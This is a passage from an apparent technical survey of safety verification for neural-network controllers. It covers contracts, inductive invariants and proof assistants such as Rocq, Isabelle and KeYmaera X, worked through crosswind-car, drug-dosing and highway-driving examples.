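$$x^+=0.5x+0.085,$$

and the tilt settles at 0.17 instead of zero. With the weaker controller $u=0.6x$, the tilt shrinks by only a tenth per step, and the same error makes it settle at 0.85. If the limit for stopping the motors lies between these values, one robot keeps balancing and the other switches its motors off. Both networks conform to their controllers with exactly the same $\varepsilon$.

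A proof that the robot stays balanced would also need equations for its motion, like those in the hybrid automata of the earlier sections. One could then treat the network as the original controller plus an unknown error of at most $\varepsilon$, and analyze the plant without using the network's weights. Attala and colleagues have not done this for the Segway.

They also concede that some work with hybrid automata can verify quantitative properties. This is not their aim, but they see a possible route to it through an existing probabilistic version of RoboChart's semantics. They count *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), by Zhi, Wang and colleagues, among the work with hybrid automata. It deals with systems whose behaviour is partly random, which often can't be classed as simply safe or unsafe. Its tool, UniQQ, first tries to prove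 that the system is safe with probability 1. If this fails, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe, for a limited or an unlimited time.

UniQQ's proofs use barrier certificates. In the basic probabilistic form, such a certificate assigns every state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the number at the starting state. If that number is 0.02, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 98%. Zhi and colleagues use a second neural network as the certificate and report results for four standard control problems. Checking that the number does not rise on average requires a description of how the next state depends on the current one, which the Segway model does not include.

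### Checking the program itself

RoboChart describes a design, so the program that runs on the robot may still contain mistakes. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) analyse the program directly in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*. Their method takes C code that calls a network as a function and tries to prove that an assertion in the code can never fail.

An ordinary program analyser has no information about the network, so it has to assume that a call to the network can return any value. A network analyser used alone has to assume that any input can occur. Christakis and colleagues connect the two. When the program analysis reaches a call, it passes on the set of inputs that can occur at that point, and the network analysis returns an over-approximation of the outputs. In a loop, the two analyses repeat this exchange until the sets stop changing.

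The test case is Racetrack, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting an obstacle. A network chooses the acceleration, and a C program moves the vehicle and checks for crashes. In a noisy variant, the program may ignore the network in any step and leave the acceleration at zero. The number of possible positions then grows exponentially with the number of steps, even from a single start.

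Unlike the Segway's software, this program includes its own plant, the code that moves the vehicle, and the tool analyses that code too. Christakis and colleagues can therefore prove a property of the vehicle's motion, namely that it doesn't crash. The plant is simple, with whole-number positions on a known map.

The analysis ran separately for each starting cell, on 26 variants of the problem. In the noisy variant, the analysis proved for most starting cells that the vehicle always reaches the goal. For some others it proved only that the vehicle does not crash. The program analysis alone, which treated the network's output as unknown, could not prove that the vehicle avoids crashes, even at its most precise setting.

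The form of the sets passed between the two analyses made a large difference. The network's eight possible moves are numbered 0 to 7. If the network can choose only moves 1 and 7, an analysis that stores a single interval must record "1 to 7" and then follow five moves that never occur. This was too imprecise for Racetrack, so Christakis and colleagues used a representation that can store several separate intervals. The proofs cover at most 50 steps because the program's loop ends there. A vehicle that has neither crashed nor arrived by then counts as stuck.

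## A car in a crosswind: one property of the function and a proof by induction

Attala and colleagues could bound how far the Segway's network deviates from the controller it replaces, but without equations of motion they could not determine how much deviation the robot tolerates. For a car that has to stay on a straight road in a changing crosswind, a few lines of algebra show how much deviation is tolerable. That limit becomes a contract for the network, and the proof that uses it holds for any length of time.

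Boyer, Green and Moore introduced the problem in 1990 in *The use of a formal simulator*, where the controller is a conventional program. They proved that the car never gets more than three units from its course, and that it returns to the course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals. A tutorial by Imandra, a company that makes a theorem prover of the same name, goes through both results. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, replace the program with a neural network and prove that the car still never leaves the road.

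### World, software and network

They write the whole system as $W(S(N))$, where $W$ is the physical world, $S$ is the conventional software and $N$ is the network. If $\Phi$ is the system-level property and $\psi$ is the contract, the proof has two parts:

$$\psi(N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{for every function } f:\ \ \psi(f)\Rightarrow\Phi(W(S(f))).$$

A network solver proves the left part. A proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq handles the right part, which contains no weights and treats the controller as an unknown function. Together, the two proofs establish $\Phi(W(S(N)))$.

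The state of the car consists of its distance $p$ from the middle of the road, its sideways velocity $v$, the wind speed $w$ and the latest sensor reading $s$. In each step,

$$w'=w+a,\qquad p'=p+v+w',\qquad s'=p'+e',\qquad v'=v+N(s',s).$$

The wind shift $a$ is at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor error $e'$ is at most 0.25. The network receives the new and the previous reading and outputs a change in velocity. The road is 6 units wide, so $p$ must stay between −3 and 3. The network and the rule that turns one state into the next are both functions, and the model contains no hybrid automaton. Time advances in steps, but a car that moves in a straight line between two points on the road stays on the road in between.

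With an exact sensor, two readings are enough to steer well. The difference $s'-s$ is how far the car moved in the last step, and without a correction it would move that far again. To be in the middle after the next step, the car must cancel both this movement and its present distance from the middle, so the ideal change in velocity is

$$-s'-(s'-s)=-2s'+s.$$

Suppose the wind increases by 1 in each of three steps and then stays the same. An ideal controller responds as follows:

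| Step | Wind | Position | Change in velocity | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The car stays one unit off course for as long as the wind keeps rising, even if that is a thousand steps, and returns to the middle as soon as the wind is steady.

### The contract and the induction

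The contract requires the network to stay close to the ideal controller:

$$|N(x_0,x_1)+2x_0-x_1|<1.25\qquad\text{whenever } |x_0|\le 3.25 \text{ and } |x_1|\le 3.25.$$

This inequality has the same form as the one for the Segway, which bounds the difference between a network and a linear controller, but here the number 1.25 comes from the road, the wind and the sensor.

Let $\delta=N(s',s)+2s'-s$ be the network's deviation. After the next wind shift $a$, the car's position is

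$$p''=p'+v'+w'+a=p'+(v+w')-2s'+s+\delta+a.$$

The equation for the position gives $v+w'=p'-p$. Substituting this, together with $s'=p'+e'$ and $s=p+e$, makes all the positions cancel:

$$p''=a-2e'+e+\delta.$$

The next position therefore depends only on the latest wind shift, two sensor errors and the network's deviation. Its absolute value is below $1+0.5+0.25+1.25=3$, so the car is on the road. The next reading is then within ±3.25, so the contract applies again. If the car starts in the middle with no wind and no sideways velocity, its first position equals the first wind shift, which is at most 1 in absolute value. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

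The requirement $|p|<3$ is not an invariant on its own. A car in the middle of the road with a sideways velocity of 10 meets it, but leaves the road in the next step. The induction also needs $q=p+v+w$, the position the car would have after the next step if the wind did not shift. The following three conditions together form an invariant:

$$|q|<2,\qquad |p|<3,\qquad |s-p|\le 0.25.$$

They put no limit on the velocity or the wind, only on the sum.

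The same calculation gives the tolerance for other conditions. If the road extends $R$ to each side, the wind shifts by at most $A$ and the sensor error is at most $E$, the network may deviate by up to $R-A-3E$. Doubling the sensor error to 0.5 reduces the tolerance from 1.25 to 0.5, and an error of two thirds reduces it to zero.

A network can violate this contract and still keep the car safe. If the network matches the ideal controller exactly for readings within 2, the car stays within 1.75 of the middle, so larger readings never occur and the network's output for them doesn't matter. More generally, the car is safe if the network stays within $d$ of the ideal controller for readings within $2+d$, for any $d$ from 0 to 1.25. The published contract is the case $d = 1.25$, which has the largest tolerance and the widest range of readings.

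The contract also does not guarantee that the car returns to the middle, which is the other property that Boyer, Green and Moore proved. The controller $-2x_0+x_1+1.2$ satisfies the contract, but in a steady wind with a perfect sensor it leaves the car 1.2 units off course permanently.

### One specification for the solver and four proof assistants

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a language for writing such contracts, also called Vehicle, and a compiler for it. According to the manual page Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, staying on the road is a property of the entire system, which the language is not designed to model. Vehicle therefore covers only the network's contract, and the proof assistant covers the rest. (ITP stands for interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant.)

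The compiler turns one specification into a loss function for training, queries for a solver, and a file that a proof assistant can read. The loss function measures how badly a network violates the contract, so training can reduce the violation. Training is not guaranteed to eliminate the violation, so the solver has to check the finished network.

The specification describes readings in metres, but the car's network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so each reading $x$ first becomes $z=(x+4)/8$. The solver is Marabou, which also checked the Segway's network, and it needs the contract in terms of the network's own inputs. Substituting $x=8z-4$ gives two queries for an output $y$ that violates the contract, with $z_0$ and $z_1$ both between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

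$$y+16z_0-8z_1\ge 5.25\qquad\text{or}\qquad y+16z_0-8z_1\le 2.75.$$

If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the contract. Someone who wrote these numbers by hand, and then wrote the contract again in the proof assistant, could easily end up with two different properties. Daggitt and colleagues (2024) call this missing link between the two proofs the "embedding gap".

The 2024 version exported contracts only to the proof assistant Agda. The 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four.

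| Proof assistant | Form of the contract | New library code (lines) | Detects a changed network file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | theorem that relies on Vehicle's stored result | 396 | yes |
| Rocq | axiom | 1,158 | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | assumption within a named context | 178 | no |
| Imandra | axiom | 1,739 | no |

Isabelle needed the least code because it already had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input. The practical argument for a shared tool is that the part of the Vehicle compiler for each proof assistant has fewer than 1,000 lines, while the parts for training and verification have about 64,000.

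None of the four proof assistants contains the network's weights. Brucker and Stell imported the weights into Isabelle and proved everything there, but only for very small networks. According to the 2024 paper, the largest network anyone had verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

### What the combined proof takes on trust

Because the weights stay outside the proof assistant, it cannot check the contract itself. Its theorem about the car is only as reliable as the following links.

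- **The solver.** As with the Segway, the proof assistant does not recheck Marabou's answer. Imandra already has a verified checker for Marabou's certificates, but Vehicle does not yet use it.
- **The network file.** Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, together with Marabou's result. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof in Agda or Rocq fails. In Isabelle and Imandra, the old proof would still succeed.
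- **The arithmetic.** Marabou reasons about exact real numbers, whereas the running network rounds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, add that ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute.
- **The compiler.** Daggitt and colleagues have machine-checked proofs that the loss functions and solver queries match the specification. For the export to proof assistants they have a proof on paper, which assumes that Vehicle's type checker is correct and does not cover the last step, writing the contract in each assistant's notation.

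Rounding is easy to allow for in this example. It adds a small error to the network's deviation, so proving the contract with 1.24 instead of 1.25 would leave room for a rounding error of up to 0.01. Someone would still have to prove that the error stays within that limit.

The last step of the export appears to contain a mistake. In the published files, Agda converts readings with $(x+4)/8$, but Rocq omits the parentheses, which makes the formula $x+4/8$. The two agree only when the reading is 0. For a reading of 3.25, the network's input should be about 0.906, but the Rocq formula gives 3.75. The Rocq induction still works because it needs only the assumed inequality. But that inequality now covers network inputs from −2.75 to 3.75, while Marabou checked inputs from 0.094 to 0.906.

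### A drug dose in continuous time

The crosswind model advances in discrete steps and, apart from the network, needs only addition. To test the method on a continuous plant, Daggitt and colleagues used the vancomycin controller from the first section, which Sirman and colleagues describe in more detail. The drug concentration must stay below the toxic limit at every moment, not just when the patient receives a dose.

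The model treats the body as a single volume $V$, with a rate $k_a$ at which it absorbs the drug and a rate $k_e$ at which it eliminates it. At time $t$ after a dose $D$, the dose contributes

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the concentration. This contribution rises until $t^*=\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$ and falls from then on. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses. (Sirman and colleagues call this sum an over-approximation, but it is exact when the elimination rate is proportional to the concentration, as it is here.)

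The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least $t^*$. At the moment of a new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses are then past their peaks and can only fall. If the total at that moment is $c$, the earlier doses never again contribute more than $c$, and the new dose contributes at most its peak. This is why the contract from the first section is enough for the induction:

$$c+C(f(c),t^*)\le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

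The published example has $k_a=4.5$, $k_e=3.5$, $V=10$ and a limit of 30. The peak then comes after 0.25 time units and adds about 0.0415 per unit of drug. At a concentration of 20, the network may output a dose of at most about 241.

These values hardly test whether the drug builds up over several doses, because doses are 2 time units apart and less than 1% of a dose's peak is left by then. The Rocq proof covers any distinct positive rates, but Marabou's check holds only for the values it receives, so each new set of patient parameters needs a new check.

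The formula for the peak contains exponentials, which Vehicle cannot express exactly. Daggitt and colleagues therefore supply decimal bounds and prove in Rocq that the exact values lie between them. The whole Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and 860 proof commands. It uses about 200 definitions and theorems from existing libraries, but they still had to add a basic fact about the derivative of the larger of two functions. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a network controller is safe over unlimited time.

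At exactly the toxic limit, the upper end of the permitted range, the contract allows no dose, but the network always outputs slightly more than zero, because Marabou cannot handle the strict inequalities that would arise otherwise. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the contract at 99% of the limit. Above that point, the network's output must be below 0.001, and the proof counts such an output as zero. A real device would also have to treat it as zero and give no drug.

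The formal theorem also has a gap at the start of treatment. Its total includes only the doses that the controller gives, not any drug already in the patient's blood, although the initial concentration influences the choice of the first dose. The same argument would cover that drug too, if its concentration is already falling.

The contract only prevents overdoses, so a controller that never gives any drug satisfies it while leaving the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they only wanted to show that a trained network can satisfy the contract.

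### Finding a contract and an invariant

In both examples, people found the contract by understanding the plant. They had to notice that the positions cancel in the car example, and that old doses are already past their peaks in the drug example. Daggitt and colleagues expect that finding the contract will usually require deep knowledge of the problem.

The contract must also use only linear constraints, because the solver, Marabou, accepts no others. Many control problems lead to nonlinear constraints. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Daggitt and colleagues therefore did not apply Vehicle to benchmarks that others had already verified with the theorem prover KeYmaera X and the nonlinear network verifier NCubeV.

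Some researchers compute invariants automatically. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) looks for the largest set of states from which some permitted command can always keep the system within its limits. In that paper, the network is part of the plant model and corrects a simpler set of equations. Such a set shows where safe control is possible, but a particular controller may still issue the wrong command.

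If someone already has a candidate invariant, a computer can do more of the remaining work. Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, check whether every step from a state in the candidate set $I$ leads back into $I$. For a network $N$ and a plant that moves in steps, the condition is

$$s\in I\ \text{ and }\ u=N(s)\ \text{ and }\ s'\in\text{next}(s,u)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s'\in I.$$

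The general-purpose solver Z3 can check this in one piece only for small networks. Zhou and Tripakis therefore insert an intermediate condition, the bridge $B$, between network and plant:

$$s\in I\ \text{ and }\ u=N(s)\ \Rightarrow\ B(s,u),\qquad\quad B(s,u)\ \text{ and }\ s'\in\text{next}(s,u)\ \Rightarrow\ s'\in I.$$

A network verifier can handle the left condition and Z3 the right one, which no longer contains the network.

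The bridge has to relate the command to the state. Consider a counter that runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, where the controller outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset. If the bridge only requires the command to be −1 or 1, it allows −1 in state 3, which leads to 4, although the controller never outputs −1 there. The separate intervals in the first section's toy system lost precision in the same way.

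Their algorithm builds the bridge from boxes of states, starting with the whole candidate set:

1. The network verifier AutoLIRPA bounds the commands that the network can give in a box.
2. Z3 checks whether every state in the box, with every command within these bounds, leads back into the candidate set. If so, the box and its bounds become part of the bridge.
3. If every such combination leads out of the set, the candidate is not an invariant and the algorithm stops.
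4. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and tries the smaller boxes.

The process could in principle run forever, but it ended in every test. The tests used an object that moves through a rectangular region, with $x'=x+0.1a$ and $y'=y+0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the network's outputs. In a noisy variant, the object moves between half and all of the intended distance. The table gives some of the run times in seconds for two-layer networks.

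| Neurons per layer | Z3 alone | With a bridge | Z3 alone, noisy | With a bridge, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.5 | 3,002 | 0.4 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 | over 3,600 | 0.5 |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.2 (refuted) | over 3,600 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.9 | over 3,600 | 5.2 |

In the refuted case, some states in the candidate set lead out of it. The system may still be safe, because the car may never reach those states, and even if it leaves the candidate set, it may stay within the safe region, which is slightly larger.

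In principle, the noise does not make the problem harder, because a proof for the exact variant would also cover the noisy one with the same network. The candidate set is a rectangle, so if a full step starts and ends inside it, every shorter step from the same point in the same direction also ends inside. Zhou and Tripakis nevertheless trained new networks for the noisy variant.

The comparison also uses a general solver, which is a weak baseline. Zhou and Tripakis report that network verifiers, including Marabou, could not check the invariant directly because the condition combines the network's input and output, as in $x+0.1a$. But the crosswind contract combines them too, and Vehicle passes it to Marabou as a linear constraint. For this simple plant, Marabou might therefore be able to check the invariant without a bridge.

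A bridge and a contract serve the same purpose in the proof. The algorithm computes a bridge for one network as a list of boxes, and someone has to supply the invariant. The crosswind contract is instead a single inequality that people derived from the plant, and the proof holds for every network that satisfies it.

### Could a reachability tool prove the crosswind result?

Daggitt and colleagues write that tools which compute reachable sets for the network and plant together, like those in the cruise-control competition, would not help to prove the crosswind theorem, because such tools usually give guarantees only for a bounded time. The usual definition of the problem supports this. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues include a finite number of steps in the definition of the system itself.

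However, Kresse and colleagues could prove their repaired cruise controllers safe for unlimited time because the reachable sets stopped growing, and Julian and Kochenderfer did the same for VerticalCAS. The crosswind car is simple enough that we can work out by hand whether its reachable sets would also stop growing.

Separate intervals for position, velocity and wind are too loose to prove that the car stays on the road for even two steps. After one step from rest, the position is between −1 and 1, and a network that satisfies the contract can set a velocity of up to 3.75 in either direction. The wind can reach 2 in the next step, so the intervals allow a position of $1+3.75+2=6.75$, far off the road, although the true position is below 2.75.

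A tool that keeps track of which command belongs to which state can avoid this excess. It would find a position below 3 at every step it computes. But it would never find that the reachable set has stopped growing, because the wind can be anywhere between −1 and 1 after one step, −2 and 2 after two, and so on without limit. The claim by Daggitt and colleagues is therefore right for the model as they wrote it.

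The difficulty disappears with a different choice of variables. The velocity and the wind affect the position only through the sum $q=p+v+w$, so the system can be written as

$$p'=q+a,\qquad s'=p'+e',\qquad q'=2p'-p+N(s',s).$$

All three variables now stay bounded. If the tool encloses the network between two planes, 1.25 above and below the ideal controller, the set stops growing after the third step, which proves safety for all time. An actual tool would have to find planes this close together for the real network, perhaps by splitting the set of readings. Someone would also have to suggest the variable $q$, the same idea that the induction needs.

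Zhou and Tripakis ran reachability tools on their example. For the exact variant with the largest network, NNV computed 50 steps in a few seconds. In other cases, both NNV and JuliaReach failed because the sets they computed were too large.

A contract also saves work when the network is retrained. A reachability tool has to repeat its whole computation. With the crosswind contract, Marabou only has to answer two queries again, and the induction stays the same.

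## A car on a highway: a hybrid model that states which actions are allowed

The crosswind contract is linear, but a contract for a car that must stop in time has to include the square of the car's speed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives such contracts from a proof about a hybrid model, then treats the network as a function and checks it against them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this method to highway driving.

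### Hybrid programs

The model is a hybrid program, which describes the same kind of behaviour as a hybrid automaton but as text instead of a graph.

| Program | Effect | Counterpart in a hybrid automaton |
|---|---|---|
| $x:=e$ | gives $x$ the value $e$ | reset |
| $x:=*$ | gives $x$ any value | reset to an arbitrary value |
| $?Q$ | continues only if $Q$ holds | guard |
| $x'=f(x)\ \&\ Q$ | follows the equation for any length of time while $Q$ holds | flow and invariant condition |
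| $\alpha\cup\beta$ | runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ | choice between switches |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ | one switch or mode after another |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeats $\alpha$ any number of times | cycle in the graph |

Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about such programs. Its formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every possible run of $\alpha$. A run may end at any point during a continuous motion, so the formula also covers the moments between control decisions. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for this logic.

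Prebet and colleagues introduce it with a very simple car. Its position $p$ must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds:

$$p>0\ \to\ \big[\big(v:=*;\ ?(p+Tv>0);\ t:=0;\ \{p'=v,\ t'=1\ \&\ t\le T\}\big)^*\big]\ p>0.$$

This controller may choose any velocity that keeps the position positive for the next $T$ seconds. A controller that permits every action meeting a condition is called a control envelope. The invariant is $p>0$. If it holds at the start of a round, every position during the round lies between $p$ and $p+Tv$, which are both positive. The invariant therefore still holds at the end of the round, so the car stays safe however many times the loop repeats.

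A network that takes $p$ and outputs $v$ is therefore safe if $p+Tv>0$ for every positive $p$. With $T=0.5$, for example, it may output any velocity above −4 at position 2.

### From the envelope to the network

The general method, which Teuber and colleagues call VerSAILLE, has four steps:

1. Write the plant and a control envelope as a hybrid program.
2. Find an invariant and prove in KeYmaera X that the program preserves it and stays safe.
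3. Derive from the envelope a formula $M(x,u)$ that is true only if the envelope permits the output $u$ for the input $x$. An existing technique called ModelPlex does this.
4. Check with a network verifier that $M(x,f(x))$ holds for every input $x$ that satisfies the invariant.

The formula in step 4 is a network contract. If the network satisfies it, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time, by induction. In any state that satisfies the invariant, the network outputs an action that the envelope allows. The proof from step 2 shows that the motion then stays safe and preserves the invariant.

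The network remains a function throughout. As with the crosswind contract, retraining it requires repeating only the network check. Step 4 can be limited to the range of inputs the network was trained on, but the guarantee then does not cover any run that leaves this range.

### When the car may accelerate

Suppose the controlled car drives at speed $v$ behind another car with speed $w$. It can always brake with at least $b$, while the car in front may brake with up to $B$, which is at least as large as $b$. The controlled car makes a new decision within $T$ seconds. If it does not come to a stop before then, it may choose the acceleration $a$ as long as the free gap $d$ between the cars satisfies

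$$d\ >\ vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}-\frac{w^2}{2B}.$$

The first two terms together give the distance the car covers before its next decision, the third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. This condition is equivalent to the one that Prebet and colleagues prove safe. *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta*, which treats the same highway problem, uses a similar formula from a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

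In an example with invented numbers, both cars drive at 30 m/s, with $b=5$ and $B=6$ m/s². The controlled car needs 90 metres to stop and the car in front needs 75.

| Action | Smallest safe gap, $T=1$ s | Smallest safe gap, $T=0.5$ s |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 15 m | 15 m |
| Hold speed | 45 m | 30 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 58.4 m | 36.35 m |

With a reaction time of one second, the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap is above 58.4 metres, and it must brake if the gap is 45 metres or less. At 15 metres or less, even immediate braking may not prevent a crash, so the proof excludes such states from the start.

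The invariant uses the same inequality, with $T$ replaced by the time left until the next decision is due. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, 5 metres more than required, and the car holds its speed while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. After half a second, the car in front is driving at 27 m/s and the gap is 49.25 metres. The required gap is then $0.5\cdot30+90-27^2/12=44.25$ metres, which still leaves 5 metres to spare. If the car in front brakes less hard, the margin grows. When the next decision is due, the gap is still large enough for braking.

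### The highway proof without a network

The highway problem comes from the 2025 case study of the formal methods conference ABZ. Prebet and colleagues model two cars on one straight lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any time. The controlled car decides at irregular intervals of at most $T$ seconds, and its braking power may vary above a guaranteed minimum. Neither car drives backward or exceeds a speed limit $V$, so the model sets a car's acceleration to zero when it stops or reaches $V$.

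The first proof shows that the cars never collide, however long the trip. The speed limit, reaction time and braking powers are symbols in the proof, so it covers all their permitted values. A second proof covers the case where the controlled car is in front. It reuses the argument for the car behind by describing the motion as seen by an observer moving at the speed limit $V$. To this observer, both cars appear to move backward, and accelerating toward the speed limit looks like braking to a stop.

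The case study's network has three outputs, and the largest one selects braking, holding speed or accelerating. For a car that drives behind another, the contract always permits braking, but it permits each of the other two actions only if the gap exceeds the threshold for that action. KeYmaera X checks all the proofs, including the simplification of the contract, in about three minutes.

### Checking a nonlinear contract

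Marabou and similar verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV, which handles polynomial constraints for ReLU networks. Their cruise-control benchmark, which uses the same equations as the model of Kresse and colleagues, shows why linear constraints are not enough. A car closing in at speed $v$ can still avoid a crash if the distance is greater than $v^2/200$, which is quadratic in $v$.

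A crude linear substitute would require a distance of 12.5 for closing speeds up to 50 and a distance of 50 for speeds from 50 to 100. At speed 60 and distance 20, the car meets the real condition, which requires only 18, but fails the substitute. NCubeV therefore uses linear approximations to narrow the search and keeps the exact condition for a final check:

1. It encloses every curve in the contract between straight pieces.
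2. It divides the input space into tiles that do not overlap, with one linear query for each tile, and passes the queries to the network verifier nnenum.
3. If nnenum finds a possible violation, NCubeV determines the region around it in which the network is a single affine formula. García Soto and Prabhakar computed regions of the same kind.
4. It substitutes this formula into the exact condition and asks the solver Z3 whether the region contains a real violation. The only variables left are the network's few inputs.

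NCubeV can list every region with a violation. Within a bounded input range, it reports a network as unsafe exactly when a violation exists. The tiles prevent a lot of repeated work. For one collision-avoidance network, the contract's logical structure allows 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints, but NCubeV needed only about 19,000 queries.

NCubeV took 87 seconds to check a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons, and found unsafe commands for about 3% of the inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, adding runs that started in the regions where NCubeV had found unsafe commands. NCubeV checked the new network in 124 seconds and found it safe except at distances below 0.08 combined with low relative speeds. For those cases, Teuber and colleagues suggest a backup controller that brakes. Six general-purpose solvers, including Z3 on its own, gave no answer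 for either network.

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR did not produce a proof. The comparison favours NCubeV because the reachability tools have to analyse the car's motion, while NCubeV's 124 seconds exclude the time spent finding and proving the invariant.

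The hardest benchmark was VerticalCAS. Each of its networks has six layers of 45 neurons, and the intruder is in level flight. Jeannin and colleagues had already developed an envelope for collision avoidance. NCubeV proved the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. It showed that six others were unsafe, taking between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first violation and between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to find them all. In one case, the system reverses an advisory to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues left out the network for "clear of conflict".

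These refutations are consistent with the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, which used smaller networks and followed only the states that can arise from an encounter with 40 seconds left. NCubeV checks every state in the envelope's invariant with 6 to 40 seconds left, including states that an encounter controlled by the networks may never reach.

### Two trained highway networks

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks for the highway car in highway-env, the case study's simulator. They trained the first in the simulator's usual traffic. For the second, they gave other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency brake at each decision, and began most runs in states from which a crash was avoidable. They also fixed the braking power at 5 m/s² and used only two layers of 16 neurons. Both networks drove without crashing in simulations like those they were trained in, but both failed verification.

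| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with a violation | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Simulated crashes from these regions, usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes from these regions, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network could have avoided its 538 crashes in normal traffic by braking. It had rarely encountered a car that braked hard. In a separate test with 1,000 random starts and a front car that always braked hard, it crashed 996 times.

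The second network had no crashes in 1,000 such runs, although its car had the fixed braking power. Its higher crash counts in the table therefore show how much random testing can miss. They do not mean that it is the worse network, because the two checks covered different traffic and the number of regions depends partly on how finely the network divides its input space.

The contract is still useful for a network that violates it, because software can evaluate the formula while the car drives. Prebet and colleagues tested two safeguards based on this idea on the first network. One replaces a forbidden action with braking, and the other picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest. With either safeguard, crashes fell from 996 to zero and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

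### Differences between specification and simulator

Prebet and colleagues trace much of the networks' unsafe behaviour to the simulator, which differs from the written specification in several ways:

| | Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Braking action | slows the car down | by default, lowers a target speed by 5 m/s |
| Braking power of the controlled car | may be as low as the guaranteed minimum | always the maximum |
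| Other cars | may brake fully at any time | rarely brake hard |
| Speeds | between 0 and $V$ | occasionally outside this range |
| Motion | continuous | in small time steps |

Because of the first difference, a car can speed up when its network selects the braking action. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. The proof therefore does not apply to the networks supplied with the case study, and Prebet and colleagues had to train their own with a different setting.

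The simulation's time steps caused some crashes that the proof rules out. In 181 of the second network's test cases in usual traffic, and in 40 with a braking front car, the simulated car crashed even when it braked fully from the start. These crashes disappeared with smaller steps. If the simulation uses the speed at the start of each step, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 91.5 metres to stop with ten steps per second, instead of the correct 90. With 100 steps per second, the error shrinks to 15 centimetres. Almost all the crashes that the network caused still occurred with the smaller steps.

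Neither the proof nor the simulation can show which of the two is closer to a real car. Prebet and colleagues treat the specification as correct, but acknowledge that other projects may not have one to rely on.

### What the method costs

Someone has to find the envelope and the invariant, and proofs in KeYmaera X usually require an expert. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, mention a model of a nuclear plant's coolant system that took an expert three days. In their procedure, the language model GPT-5 proposes a proof, KeYmaera X checks it, and GPT-5 summarises any failure before trying again. This proved all five of their case studies, with a limit of 24 dollars in model calls for each, whereas KeYmaera X's own automation had proved none. None of the five contains a neural network, but steps 1 and 2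 do not need one, so expert time is likely to become a smaller obstacle.

Software can also search for the envelope. *CESAR* (2023) describes a method that computes the conditions under which each action is safe. In one result, a train may always brake but may accelerate only if the end of the track is far enough away. Kabra and colleagues extended this approach with GPT-5 and obtained verified envelopes for four of their five cases.

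According to *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), the drone's motion is too complex for KeYmaera X. The researchers gave up on a proof for unlimited time and studied two simpler problems, one with a bounded time horizon and one about the network without the full dynamics.

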